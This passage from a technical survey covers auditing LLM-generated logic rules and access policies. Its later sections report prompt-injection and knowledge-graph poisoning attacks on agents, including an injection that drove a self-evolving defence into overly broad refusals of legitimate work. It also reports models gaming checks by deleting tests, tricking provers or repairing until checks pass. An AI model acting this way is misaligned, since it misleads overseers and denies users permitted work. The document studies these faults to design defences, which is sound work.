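Translators may also replace an unusual statement with a more plausible one. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction" and tests for it with 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and altered versions of them. All the models trained specifically for formalization often corrected faulty steps instead of translating them. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did this much less often. If a company really requires 120 months of service before a sabbatical, two translators might both write 12,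 and the comparison would find no difference.

Clark and Katz avoid relying on a second language model. Their system, FOL-Proof, derives the comparison formulas from a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand:

1. The grammar produces the possible structures of a sentence.
2. A program works out the possible readings of each structure. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book.
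3. Another program translates each reading into a formula.
4. A solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

FOL-Proof accepts the formula if it matches a reading. It rejects the formula only if a complete search finds no match among the readings it can translate. Otherwise, it abstains.

On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula that contained one error, FOL-Proof made the right decision every time. It also agreed with the benchmark's labels on at least 99.7% of the translations that three small models had produced. Clark and Katz then let a solver answer a question only if FOL-Proof had accepted every formula involved. All the solver's answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions on three benchmarks.

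These benchmarks use simple, artificial English. A program also needs a profile of each subject's naming and modelling conventions. Clark and Katz built these profiles with a language model's help and tested them on benchmark cases. Results would probably be worse on an unfamiliar handbook. FOL-Proof's logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't check a rule that compares an employee's tenure with twelve months.

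The grammar can also permit a reading that speakers would not ordinarily intend. FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P" in five cases. Given a policy stating only that some contractors are not eligible, it might therefore accept a rule that no contractor is eligible. Clark and Katz acknowledge that this reading is unusual but call it coherent.

### A language model as judge

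A language model can also compare a rule directly with its source text. Unlike a grammar, it can handle any wording, and it may catch errors that formal checks miss, such as the changes of meaning in the UniProt queries.

Small models are unreliable judges. On the long sentences that Clark and Katz used, the best of three small models accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also about half of the faulty ones. Frontier models do much better if they receive the full context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) compares their verdicts on the same translations with the full context and with part of it missing, which makes "undecidable" the right answer.

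| Judge | Right with full context | Recognized missing context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.9% | 2.4% |

Policies often put a definition or exception in a different chapter from the rule it modifies. If the judge receives only the page that grants parental leave, it will probably approve a generated rule that fails to exclude staff on probation. Every other check in this section could miss this omission if it used only that page.

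A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In the Texas experiment, the prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to examine the three translations in order and stop at the first error. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first translation for 85% of the failed traffic rules. When Amrollahi and colleagues prompted it to consider all three translations together, that share fell to 9% for the same rules.

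### How often different models make the same mistake

Adding an auditor helps only if it catches faults that the others miss. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of wrong rules, and a rule passes only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, a wrong rule passes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they always miss the same rules, the probability stays at 10%.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If each auditor misses a share p of the wrong rules, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

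Pr(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of correlation in a task where judges had to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If the same correlation applied to the two auditors, they would both miss 6.0% of wrong rules:

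| Correlation | Wrong rules that both miss | Out of 1,000 wrong rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

The correlation could be higher or lower for policy rules. Using models from different companies may not help much, since the correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so using one as an auditor would cause many false alarms.

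Larger panels have the same weakness. A panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For the three frontier models, that is 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges from seven model families provide about as much information as two independent judges.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often. The effect is stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.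 A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

Programs written by coding agents from the same specification can share errors, but majority voting can still reduce failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 programs from a specification for a missile-defence system. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

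Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but 24% to 27% when one model wrote all the programs. Replacing models with people wouldn't remove the problem. A 1986 experiment gave the missile-defence specification to 27 human programmers, and their failures were strongly correlated too.

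Giving judges better evidence can help more than adding judges. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to detect altered facts. Without a reference text, all three accepted the same false claim 3 to 18 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With a trusted reference, all three never accepted the same false claim. For a policy audit, the reference would be every passage that affects the rule. Someone or something other than the judge has to collect those passages, since even frontier judges rarely notice when one is missing.

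The 10% miss rate may also be too optimistic if developers measure it with randomly planted errors. The errors in a generated rule come from a language model, and a similar model auditing the rule may repeat them. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

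### Repair towards a passing check

Many systems send the results of these checks back to the model and ask it to revise its work. In the cash-machine experiment, Skaperdas and colleagues used SHACL violations, reasoner errors and failed competency questions as feedback, and tried four rules for when to stop.

| Version | F1 | Questions passed | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft, no repair | 0.48 | 11 of 21 | 156 |
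| Draft using supplied vocabulary, no repair | 0.25 | 12 of 21 | 438 |
| Repair, stopping when no serious violations remain | 0.31 | 11 of 21 | 314 |
| Repair for three rounds | 0.34 | 11 of 21 | 266 |
| Repair until violations are gone and questions pass | 0.04 | 4 of 21 | 871 |
| Repair continuing even without violations | 0.03 | 16 of 21 | 2,380 |

Skaperdas and colleagues conclude that repair helps only with conservative stopping rules. The two versions with those rules had a higher F1 than the unrepaired draft that used the supplied vocabulary, but a lower F1 than the plain draft. Even the improvement may not come from repair, because in the three-round version the graph used for scoring had 266 statements both before the first repair and after the last, and it passed 11 questions throughout. These results come from single runs with an old model, and a newer one might repair its drafts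 much better.

The version that passed the most questions was among the worst ontologies. Only 43 of its 2,380 statements matched the reference, compared with 67 of 156 in the plain draft. The model could pass a yes-or-no query by adding a matching statement, whether or not the requirements supported it. SHACL validation was also a poor guide to quality. It reported no violations during the three-round repair, while the number of classes used but not declared rose from 37 to 304.

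Repair can therefore remove a warning without correcting the fault. Suppose a model writes 100 rules, 20 of them wrong, and a check flags 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 88 rules that pass, 8 are wrong (9%). The model then revises the 12 flagged rules until they pass, but corrects only 4 of them. Now all 100 rules pass, so no warnings point to the 16 that are still wrong. There are fewer faults in total, but the share of passing rules that are wrong has risen from 9% to 16%.

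How much this matters depends on how closely the check matches the intent. When Clark and Katz had a model revise 500 formulas that FOL-Proof had rejected, 4.8% passed after a simple request to try again, 22.8% after a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when the model also saw formulas for acceptable readings. Those were the readings closest to the faulty formula, so for an ambiguous sentence, the repair could have favoured the reading nearest the mistake. In AutoCedar, all 19 wrong policies passed the plans that guided their repair, which shows the same risk when the target is flawed.

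In round-trip repair, the model can reach agreement without changing the rule. On traffic law, Claude identified one of the two later translations as the error in about three quarters of the repair rounds. Repairing those translations changes only the English description or the second formula, not the first formula, which a company would use. Some of the increase in agreement from 44.7% to 85.3% therefore came from repairing the test rather than the rules. Amrollahi and colleagues kept their measure of drift out of the repair loop, so the model could not optimise for it. Developers can do the same by reserving at least one check, or a set of questions with known answers, for after the repairs.

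### The eight checks compared

| Check | Input | What it detects | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | One rule and the schema | Invalid notation, undeclared terms, wrong types | "Or" instead of "and" in the leave rule |
| Consistency | All the rules or axioms | Contradictions | Everyone with a contract is an employee, with no disjointness axiom |
| Vacuity | One rule and all the others | Rules that cannot apply or change a decision | An exclusion based on a variable that no translation uses |
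| Pitfall scanner | The ontology | Patterns that suggest bad design | `AgencyWorker` under `Employee` |
| Competency questions | The ontology and a set of queries | Missing classes and relations | Parental leave granted to the wrong staff |
| Round trip | One formula, its English description and a new formula | Formulas that change in translation | A probation clause that the first translation dropped |
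| Independent formalization | The source text and two formulas | Differences between two readings | 12 months in both formulas where the text says 120 |
| Language model as judge | The source text and the rule | Changes of meaning | A missing exception from a chapter that the judge did not receive |

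## Human review and testing

Someone who knows the policy has to decide what an unclear sentence in it was meant to require, because automated audits can't determine this. The same person can correct faulty rules and write tests. An and colleagues measured what this work adds in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, in which the exception for denied boarding contradicted the general rule.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

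The case study compares the policy model that Amazon's service produced with a version that people spent several person-hours correcting. An and colleagues tested both on 62 items, which they labeled by hand. The items came from three sources in roughly equal numbers: statements copied from the policy, question-and-answer pairs from a language model, and pairs that three people wrote.

| | Without vetting | With vetting |
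|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (recall) | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 18 (11.1%) | 0 of 18 |
| Approvals that were wrong | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 0 of 20 |

Vetting nearly doubled the number of correct answers that the service approved, though it still failed to approve 24 of the 44. The drop in wrong approvals could be chance. If the two wrong approvals had fallen at random among all 33 approvals, both would have landed in the unvetted group 15% of the time. Even with no errors in 20 approvals, the true error rate could be as high as

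1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that the tests had no influence on the corrections, but the vetters kept only about a third of the items out of the process. If a third of the 20 approvals came from those items, there were about seven, and the limit rises to 35%. An and colleagues don't report the results for the held-out items separately.

People contributed most clearly by settling what the policy meant. The policy didn't specify, for example, what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. The service's verdicts helped them find other faults. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and NO_TRANSLATIONS usually pointed to variables that needed work, and IMPOSSIBLE pointed to rules that conflicted. A wrong VALID doesn't signal a fault, so someone notices it only if a test covers that case.

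### Reviewing 1,467 rules

An and colleagues consider manual inspection a strong check if people carefully review every rule, but acknowledge that this is hard when there are many complex rules. The 274-page document yielded 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 data types. Reading every rule once, at two minutes each, would take 49 hours. If 99% of the rules are right, about 15 are wrong, and a reviewer who read a random sample of 100 rules would have about a 35% chance of seeing none of those 15.

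Rules can also be right individually and wrong together. The number of pairs is

1,467 × 1,466 / 2 = 1,075,311.

Many pairs of rules share no variables and are unlikely to affect each other, and a solver can search the remaining pairs for contradictions. But a pair can be faulty even if the rules don't contradict each other. For example, the looser of the two leave rules let part-time staff qualify.

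AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* limits each source document to 50,000 characters and recommends testing a small part of the rules before adding more. At about four characters per token, the 274-page document is about eleven times that limit. Smaller batches are easier to review, but someone reviewing the leave chapter may not know that a later batch contains an exception to it.

### How well people find errors

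Reading every rule helps only if the reader can recognize the wrong ones. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people could judge formal specifications of a robot's behaviour. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a simple game of capture the flag and had to decide whether each one was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether some plans that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

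On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer of access rules could make the same mistake by confirming that gold customers can get refunds without checking who else can.

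Experience helped a little. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident in their answers, but just as confident when they were wrong.

The experiment also compared three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and English text with every symbol translated. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is a reason for caution about relying on readable rules. It doesn't show whether a language model's fluent explanation would make people miss more errors, because the English in the experiment was a literal rendering of the formula, without any argument that the formula was right.

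Leave rules are probably easier to judge than these specifications, which concerned sequences of events over time. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues review, students in a formal methods class interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time. Most policy rules are implications, but the students had training that few personnel managers have.

There is less evidence from more realistic tasks. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten security experts to assess rules that language models had written for detecting network attacks. The syntax was generally correct, but the experts found faulty logic in 12% of cases and considered the rules only partly fit for use. These results are expert opinions, so they don't measure how many faults the experts missed. The comparison of finished policies in the AutoCedar work has the same limitation.

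In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two psychologists read a software specification without being told that it contained planted errors. All three noticed an ethical problem, only the programmer noticed a security flaw, and nobody fully identified a logical contradiction. Three readers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the pattern suggests that a company needs reviewers who know the subject and others who know the logic.

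### What the review aids can reveal

Amazon's service offers several aids for people who don't read formal logic. These aids differ most in whether they can reveal that the model left out a rule.

| Aid | What it shows | Can it reveal a missing rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured English | What each existing rule requires | No |
| Source links | Which statements support each rule, and how many rules each statement supports | Yes, if a statement has no rules |
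| Fidelity scores | How much of the document the policy covers, and how closely the rules match it | A low coverage score can suggest one |
| Generated scenarios | Situations that the rules allow | Yes, if the schema has the necessary variables |
| Generated questions and answers | How the policy handles examples from the document | Yes, if an example depends on the missing rule |

A program produces the structured English from templates such as "if … then …", which prevents a language model from misdescribing a rule.

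The source links appear in a table of short statements taken from the document. If the statement "Staff on probation cannot take parental leave" has no linked rules, a personnel manager can see the omission without reading any logic. The omission is harder to see if the handbook puts all the conditions in one sentence, such as "Full-time staff can take leave after a year unless they are on probation." That statement may link to one rule that leaves out probation, and the table would show a normal count of one rule.

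The links also show which rules have no source, and AWS advises customers to verify or remove these. The model may have invented some of them, but others may be necessary, such as the converse leave rule, which the handbook does not state because readers are expected to infer it by common sense.

Reviewing scenarios is a good way to find a missing converse rule. A solver generates a situation that the rules allow, and a person decides whether it should be possible. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a full-time employee with three months of service who is eligible for leave. If the reviewer rejects the scenario and explains why, the service proposes a rule that excludes it.

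No scenario can include probation if the schema has no variable for it. A reviewer's mistake can also persist, because the service saves each approved scenario as a test with the expected result SATISFIABLE. If a reviewer wrongly approves the scenario of the employee with three months of service, that test will fail as soon as someone adds the correct rule.

### Where the fidelity scores come from

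The fidelity report contains two overall scores from 0 to 1. Coverage measures how much of the source document the policy represents, and accuracy measures how faithfully the rules represent the document. The service produces the report by breaking the document into statements and linking them to rules and variables. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport*, each rule can have its own accuracy score and a written justification.

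AWS defines the scores without giving a formula or an error rate, so a company can't tell from an accuracy score of 0.95 how many rules are wrong. The written justifications suggest that a language model assigns the scores. If so, the scores have the same weaknesses as any language model's judgments.

A similar check in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) suggests how much such a score could help. A language model compared access rules with the sentences they came from. It found 94.6% of 650 inserted errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of 691 correct rules. A second model found 85.1% of the errors. Together, the two missed only four, about as many as expected if their misses were independent.

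If the first model did equally well on the 1,467 rules, it would flag about 14 of the 15 wrong rules, along with 65 correct ones. A person would then have 79 rules to read closely instead of 1,467. But real errors may be harder to find than inserted ones. Comparing each rule with the sentence it came from also can't reveal an exception in another chapter.

A fidelity report can also compare the rules with an inaccurate source document. AWS suggests having a language model rewrite complicated prose as if-then rules and using the result as the source document. If the rewrite drops the probation clause, the policy can cover the new text completely and still omit the clause. AWS tells customers to check the rewritten text against the original, and the fidelity report can't replace that check.

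### Tests with the same mistakes as the policy

The value of a test depends on where its expected result comes from. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGeneratedTestCase* defines the expected results of generated tests relative to the policy, so VALID means that the answer follows from the policy's rules. If the policy wrongly lets staff on probation take leave, a generated test can have VALID as the expected result for an answer that says they may, and the policy passes because the solver is consistent with itself. Such a test can still show whether the language model translates a question correctly, or whether a later edit changes a verdict.

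Since November 2025, the service has also generated test questions and answers from the source document (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). These tests can catch a rule that the first translation lost. But if the model that writes the tests misreads an ambiguous clause in the same way as the model that wrote the rules, the incorrect rule will pass the test. Neither kind of test can catch a mistake in the document itself.

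Software verification has a similar problem when a model writes a specification while looking at faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that wrongly let incorrect programs pass. Some were too weak to exclude the fault, but in more cases the fault had misled the model. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 specifications were due to the model being misled and 12 were too weak in one setting, compared with 21 and 13 in another. These cases were much rarer than specifications that failed verification on the faulty code, but unlike those failures, they give the user a false proof of correctness.

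### Changing a policy until its tests pass

In June 2026 AWS introduced a workflow that works out what changes a policy needs to pass its tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes the steps:

1. The customer supplies the policy, its tests, one to five source documents and, optionally, instructions.
2. The system proposes a change, simulates its effect on the tests and adjusts it if they still fail.
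3. A review screen lists the changed rules and variables, and the result of every test before and after.
4. The customer accepts or discards the whole proposal.

AWS demonstrates this on a leave policy with four tests. In one test, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that he qualifies for parental leave. The expected result is INVALID, but the service returns VALID because a rule makes anyone with at least six months of service eligible. The system deletes that rule and adds one that makes part-time employees ineligible. All four tests then pass, and AWS tells the customer in its walkthrough to accept the changes.

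But the deleted rule also granted leave to a full-time employee with eight months of service. Unless another rule grants that employee leave, a correct "yes" will now return SATISFIABLE, and the service will no longer approve it. A better repair would have kept the rule and added full-time status to its condition. The four tests can't distinguish the two repairs unless at least one test covers a full-time employee who qualifies only through the deleted rule.

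This example makes the service over-restrictive, but the same process could make it over-permissive. Suppose a test fails because the service denies leave to a full-time employee with two years of service who should qualify. The system could make the test pass with a rule that grants leave to all full-time staff, including those who started yesterday.

AWS warns that optimizing for tests can pull a rule away from the source document. It recommends comparing fidelity reports from before and after a change, and rejecting the change if accuracy drops. But it also advises customers to trust the test results over the list of changes. That is sensible when a change that looks good breaks a test, but it's bad advice when the tests pass, because in the walkthrough a reader could see from the list of changes that the rule granting leave had disappeared.

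There is still a good case for the workflow. People can write tests that capture intent the handbook leaves out, and repairing the rules to pass those tests brings the policy closer to that intent. Subject experts also don't have to edit formal logic, and the workflow reruns every saved test after each change. Microsoft's *Policy Testing* argues that checking output by eye works for five rules but not for a policy with many roles and exceptions, where one typing error can change a decision without anyone noticing.

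SASY's *Confidence Report (experimental)* describes a similar loop, in which a service translates English policies into logic and rewrites the result until all its assertions pass or time runs out. It also reports independent checks and, if those fail, directs the user to review the results and clarify the English policy.

### Held-out tests written by other people

Tests kept out of the repair process are most useful if they come from people who didn't write or correct the rules, and preferably haven't seen them, and if they are based on past decisions or on what the policy's owners say they want. A test about an employee on probation can then fail even if the document, the schema and every generated test omit probation. The tests should include both answers the service should approve and answers it should refuse.

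Once someone uses a failed held-out test to correct the policy, passing it is no longer independent evidence, and a new test has to replace it. The number of tests matters too. Even if the service approves none of the wrong answers in an independently chosen set, its true rate of wrong approvals could still be this high at 95% confidence:

| Wrong answers tested, none approved | Highest plausible rate of wrong approvals |
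|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Ryanair study had 18 wrong answers, and the vetters had used some of them while correcting the policy. A company that wants evidence for a rate below 1% would need about 300 new wrong answers. Writing them could easily take longer than the several hours An and colleagues spent on the corrections.

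## Deliberate corruption of generated rules

The errors described so far were accidents, but a generated rule can also be wrong because someone gains from it. An outsider might plant text in a document that the generator reads, so the basic defence is to generate rules only from sources that outsiders can't change. The model that writes the rules may also have to complete a task under them, which gives it an incentive to write loose ones. In that case, the basic defence is to have someone else write the rules.

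Error rates are a poor measure of the risk from deliberate faults. If a permission rule is wrong in one case per thousand, a company might expect about one wrong approval per thousand requests. But an outsider who knows about the fault can send only requests that exploit it.

### Poisoned knowledge graphs

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested systems in which a language model builds a knowledge graph from documents and then uses it to answer questions. They simulated an outsider who could edit a few words in the documents but had no access to the graph or the model.

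One attack targeted the answers to chosen questions and succeeded 93.1% of the time after changing 48 of 94,496 words. The other made it less clear which names and pronouns referred to the same thing, so single entities appeared in the graph as several. It changed 60 of 134,072 words and cut the accuracy of answers from 95% to 50%. Existing defences detected neither attack. *KEPo* (2026) describes a related attack that forges an account of how a fact changed over time, which leads models to prefer the false version when the graph contains both the true and false versions.

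These attacks corrupted facts rather than rules, and a language model read the results. A solver would probably do no better, because it takes the facts in the graph as premises. An ontology could catch a planted fact of the wrong type but would rarely catch a false value of the right type, as with the swapped constants in the UniProt queries. Planted records could also change an ontology derived from the data. With the threshold used for UniProt, five such records could make a false pattern acceptable.

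### An attack that made the rules too strict

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that writes new rules from the attacks it observes. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did harm. If so, the model writes a security rule, which SED stores for later tasks.

Noor and Jiang used a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads, to get the agent to add an outside user to a private Slack channel. When the agent complied, SED detected the attack. But SED often then wrote a rule against membership changes in general, when the right rule was to ignore membership requests from untrusted text.

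Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks (five tasks in each of ten runs). After one planted instruction, it completed 18 of 50. The attack did not affect unrelated tasks. The original injection failed in all 60 later attempts, so a company that measured only blocked attacks would have seen a perfect score.

In a second batch of runs, Noor and Jiang tried two repairs:

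| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Rule writer also sees a similar legitimate request | 82% | 72% |
| New rule must pass a test for breadth | 88% | 60% |

For the breadth test, a model invents eight legitimate requests of the kind the new rule covers. A program then checks whether the rule applies only to requests from untrusted sources, and a model checks whether the rule would refuse any of the eight. A rule that fails can be rewritten up to twice. Of 25 proposed rules in the Nemotron runs, 15 were already narrow enough, nine were narrow enough after rewriting, and one stayed too broad.

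Some refusals continued even when the stored rule contained the right exception, because SED relies on the agent to apply the rule. A solver would apply the exception correctly, but it would also enforce an overly broad rule every time.

The attack works only if the agent follows the planted instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted 16 attempts. Noor and Jiang tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, such as planting false reports of harm, and none worked. But SED can write bad rules without an attacker. Its judge sometimes classified legitimate actions as harmful, including adding a colleague to a channel, though Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often.

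### Generating policies from trusted context

SED learns from whatever its agent reads. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose keeping such text away from the rule writer. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as answering urgent work emails.
2. A language model receives the task and the trusted context, and writes a policy for that task. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why.
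3. A program checks every action against the policy. If it refuses one, the agent sees the reason and can try something else.

The agent can read everything, but the policy writer sees only what the developer allows. In the prototype, the policy writer could see the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, the names of files and folders, and the tools' documentation, but not email bodies or file contents. For the task above, the policy let the agent send emails only from the user's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting emails.

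Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype five times on each of 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They also asked the agent, in a planted email, to forward messages about security problems.

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
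| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |

The agent completed two fewer of the 20 tasks with Conseca, about the same drop as with the loose fixed policy. Both blocked harmless steps, such as creating an empty file, and the basic agent couldn't find a way around the blocks. The evidence on security is limited because it comes from one planted email.

Conseca did allow forwarding for one task, carrying out the instructions in urgent emails. Restricting the policy writer to trusted context is most limiting for tasks like this, because the actions required depend on emails it can't read. It therefore has to permit too much or too little.

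*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with rules that refer to data the agent has not yet read. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The policy requires the agent to list the transactions first and permits a payment only if the recipient and amount match one of them. The transactions supply values for the rule but can't change it. If the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list, Sapien generates more rules after the agent reads it. Anyone who can edit the document can then influence those rules, although Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is what the user asked for.

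The evaluation used the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks with planted instructions, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for the list. With a policy, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

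Most of the remaining attacks altered content that the rules couldn't check, such as the text of a message. But 16% of those on Toolathlon exploited a rule that was looser than necessary, even though no outsider had influenced it. Using only trusted context to generate rules keeps planted text from influencing them, but it doesn't prevent ordinary translation errors.

Both systems trust the tools' documentation. This is risky because, as *TRUSTDESC* (2026) shows, anyone can publish a tool with a misleading description, and a user who installs it brings that text into the trusted context. *TRUSTDESC* instead derives the description from the tool's code. File names pose a similar risk because the sender of an attachment chooses its name. *Trident* (2026) is stricter and treats every source as untrusted by default. An administrator writes the basic policy in advance and may declare a source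 trusted only if no attacker can write to it.

### Authors with a stake in loose rules

Suppose policy Q allows everything policy P allows, and more. Any sequence of actions that completes a task under P is also allowed under Q, so a model that gains only from completing the task has no reason, in principle, to prefer P. In practice, a tight policy can help by keeping an agent on course. Agents took about 20% fewer steps with Sapien on the Toolathlon tasks they completed both with and without it.

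The best evidence that models weaken the standards they must meet comes from software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reviews ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some models deleted tests, and others redefined what an operator does. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had open models write formal specifications for C programs. Some of these specifications passed only because the models tricked the prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% when the researchers excluded these cases.

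Pressure to pass verification doesn't always produce weak specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models using a verifier's results as the reward. A growing share of the models' specifications both passed and were stronger than the reference specifications.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether models loosen the permission policies that bind them, and probably none has done so for ontologies. The closest evidence is from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), whose system *Progent* generates and updates policies for agents. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when GPT-4o also wrote the policy, and less than 5% of the time with every policy writer they tried. These results don't suggest that the agent's own model wrote looser rules. But the policy writer gained nothing from completing the task, and the experiment counted successful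 attacks, not unnecessary permissions.

A direct test could use requirements with gold-standard policies, like the 200 in the AutoCedar experiment. A model would translate each requirement twice, once into a policy that binds the model itself and once into a policy that binds another agent. A solver would then compare how often each version allows something that the gold policy forbids. Both versions are needed because loose rules alone don't show a motive. Most of the wrong policies in AutoCedar were over-permissive, even though nothing rewarded looseness.

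Companies can also have a stake in the rules used to check their agents. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) translates the privacy policies of AI agents into formal rules and checks the agents against them. Many of these policies contained no explicit safeguard for social security numbers, so a faithful translation would not have protected those numbers. The tool blocks such data under a separate rule that overrides the company's policy.

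### What each defence covers

| Defence | Planted text | Author with a stake | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the rules before the task | Text that the agent reads later | Loosening during the task | Rules that were bad from the start |
| Separate author and subject | Only if the author can't read the text | Yes | Mistakes that both models share |
| Record each rule's source | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit the record | Errors in a trusted source |
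| Review newly allowed requests | Yes | Yes | A loose first version, careless approval |
| Deny by default | Partly | Partly | Permissions that a rule wrongly grants |

A company can calculate an agent's permissions when it assigns the task, before the agent reads anything else. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does not cover policies that let an agent change them.

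**Separating author and subject.** In *SpecGuard* (2026), one model writes a formal specification of a programming task without seeing the tests, so a fault in the tests can't spread to the specification. A second model formalizes the tests, and a program checks whether the two agree. *SWE-Proof* (2026) suggests that an independent specification can help. Agents that wrote their own specifications resolved no more software issues, while a correct specification from outside raised the share resolved from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%. The agents probably lacked the skill to write good specifications rather than having a motive to write bad ones, but an independent specification helps with either problem.

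**Recording sources.** Mondl and colleagues label each generated rule with the policy clause or code it came from, so a reviewer can look for rules based on untrusted text. Li and colleagues also record the source of every premise in their symbolic store, and removing a source also removes the stored conclusions that depend on it. The agent must not control these records. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of students who programmed with agents, warns that an agent can write backdated specifications and rewrite a project's history. It recommends checking both against a log outside the project, such as the hosting platform's.

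**Reviewing changes.** Progent updates its policy during a task based on what the tools return. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that malicious text in those results could lead the model to relax the rules. A later version of Progent uses a solver to compare each update with the current policy, much as Cedar's tools do. Updates that allow no new calls take effect automatically, and someone must approve the rest. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The solver checks one tool at a time, so it can identify each tool whose permissions have grown, even when there are too many newly allowed calls to list.

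| Setting on AgentDojo | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written from the task, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a careful person reviewing expansions and the first policy | 0% |

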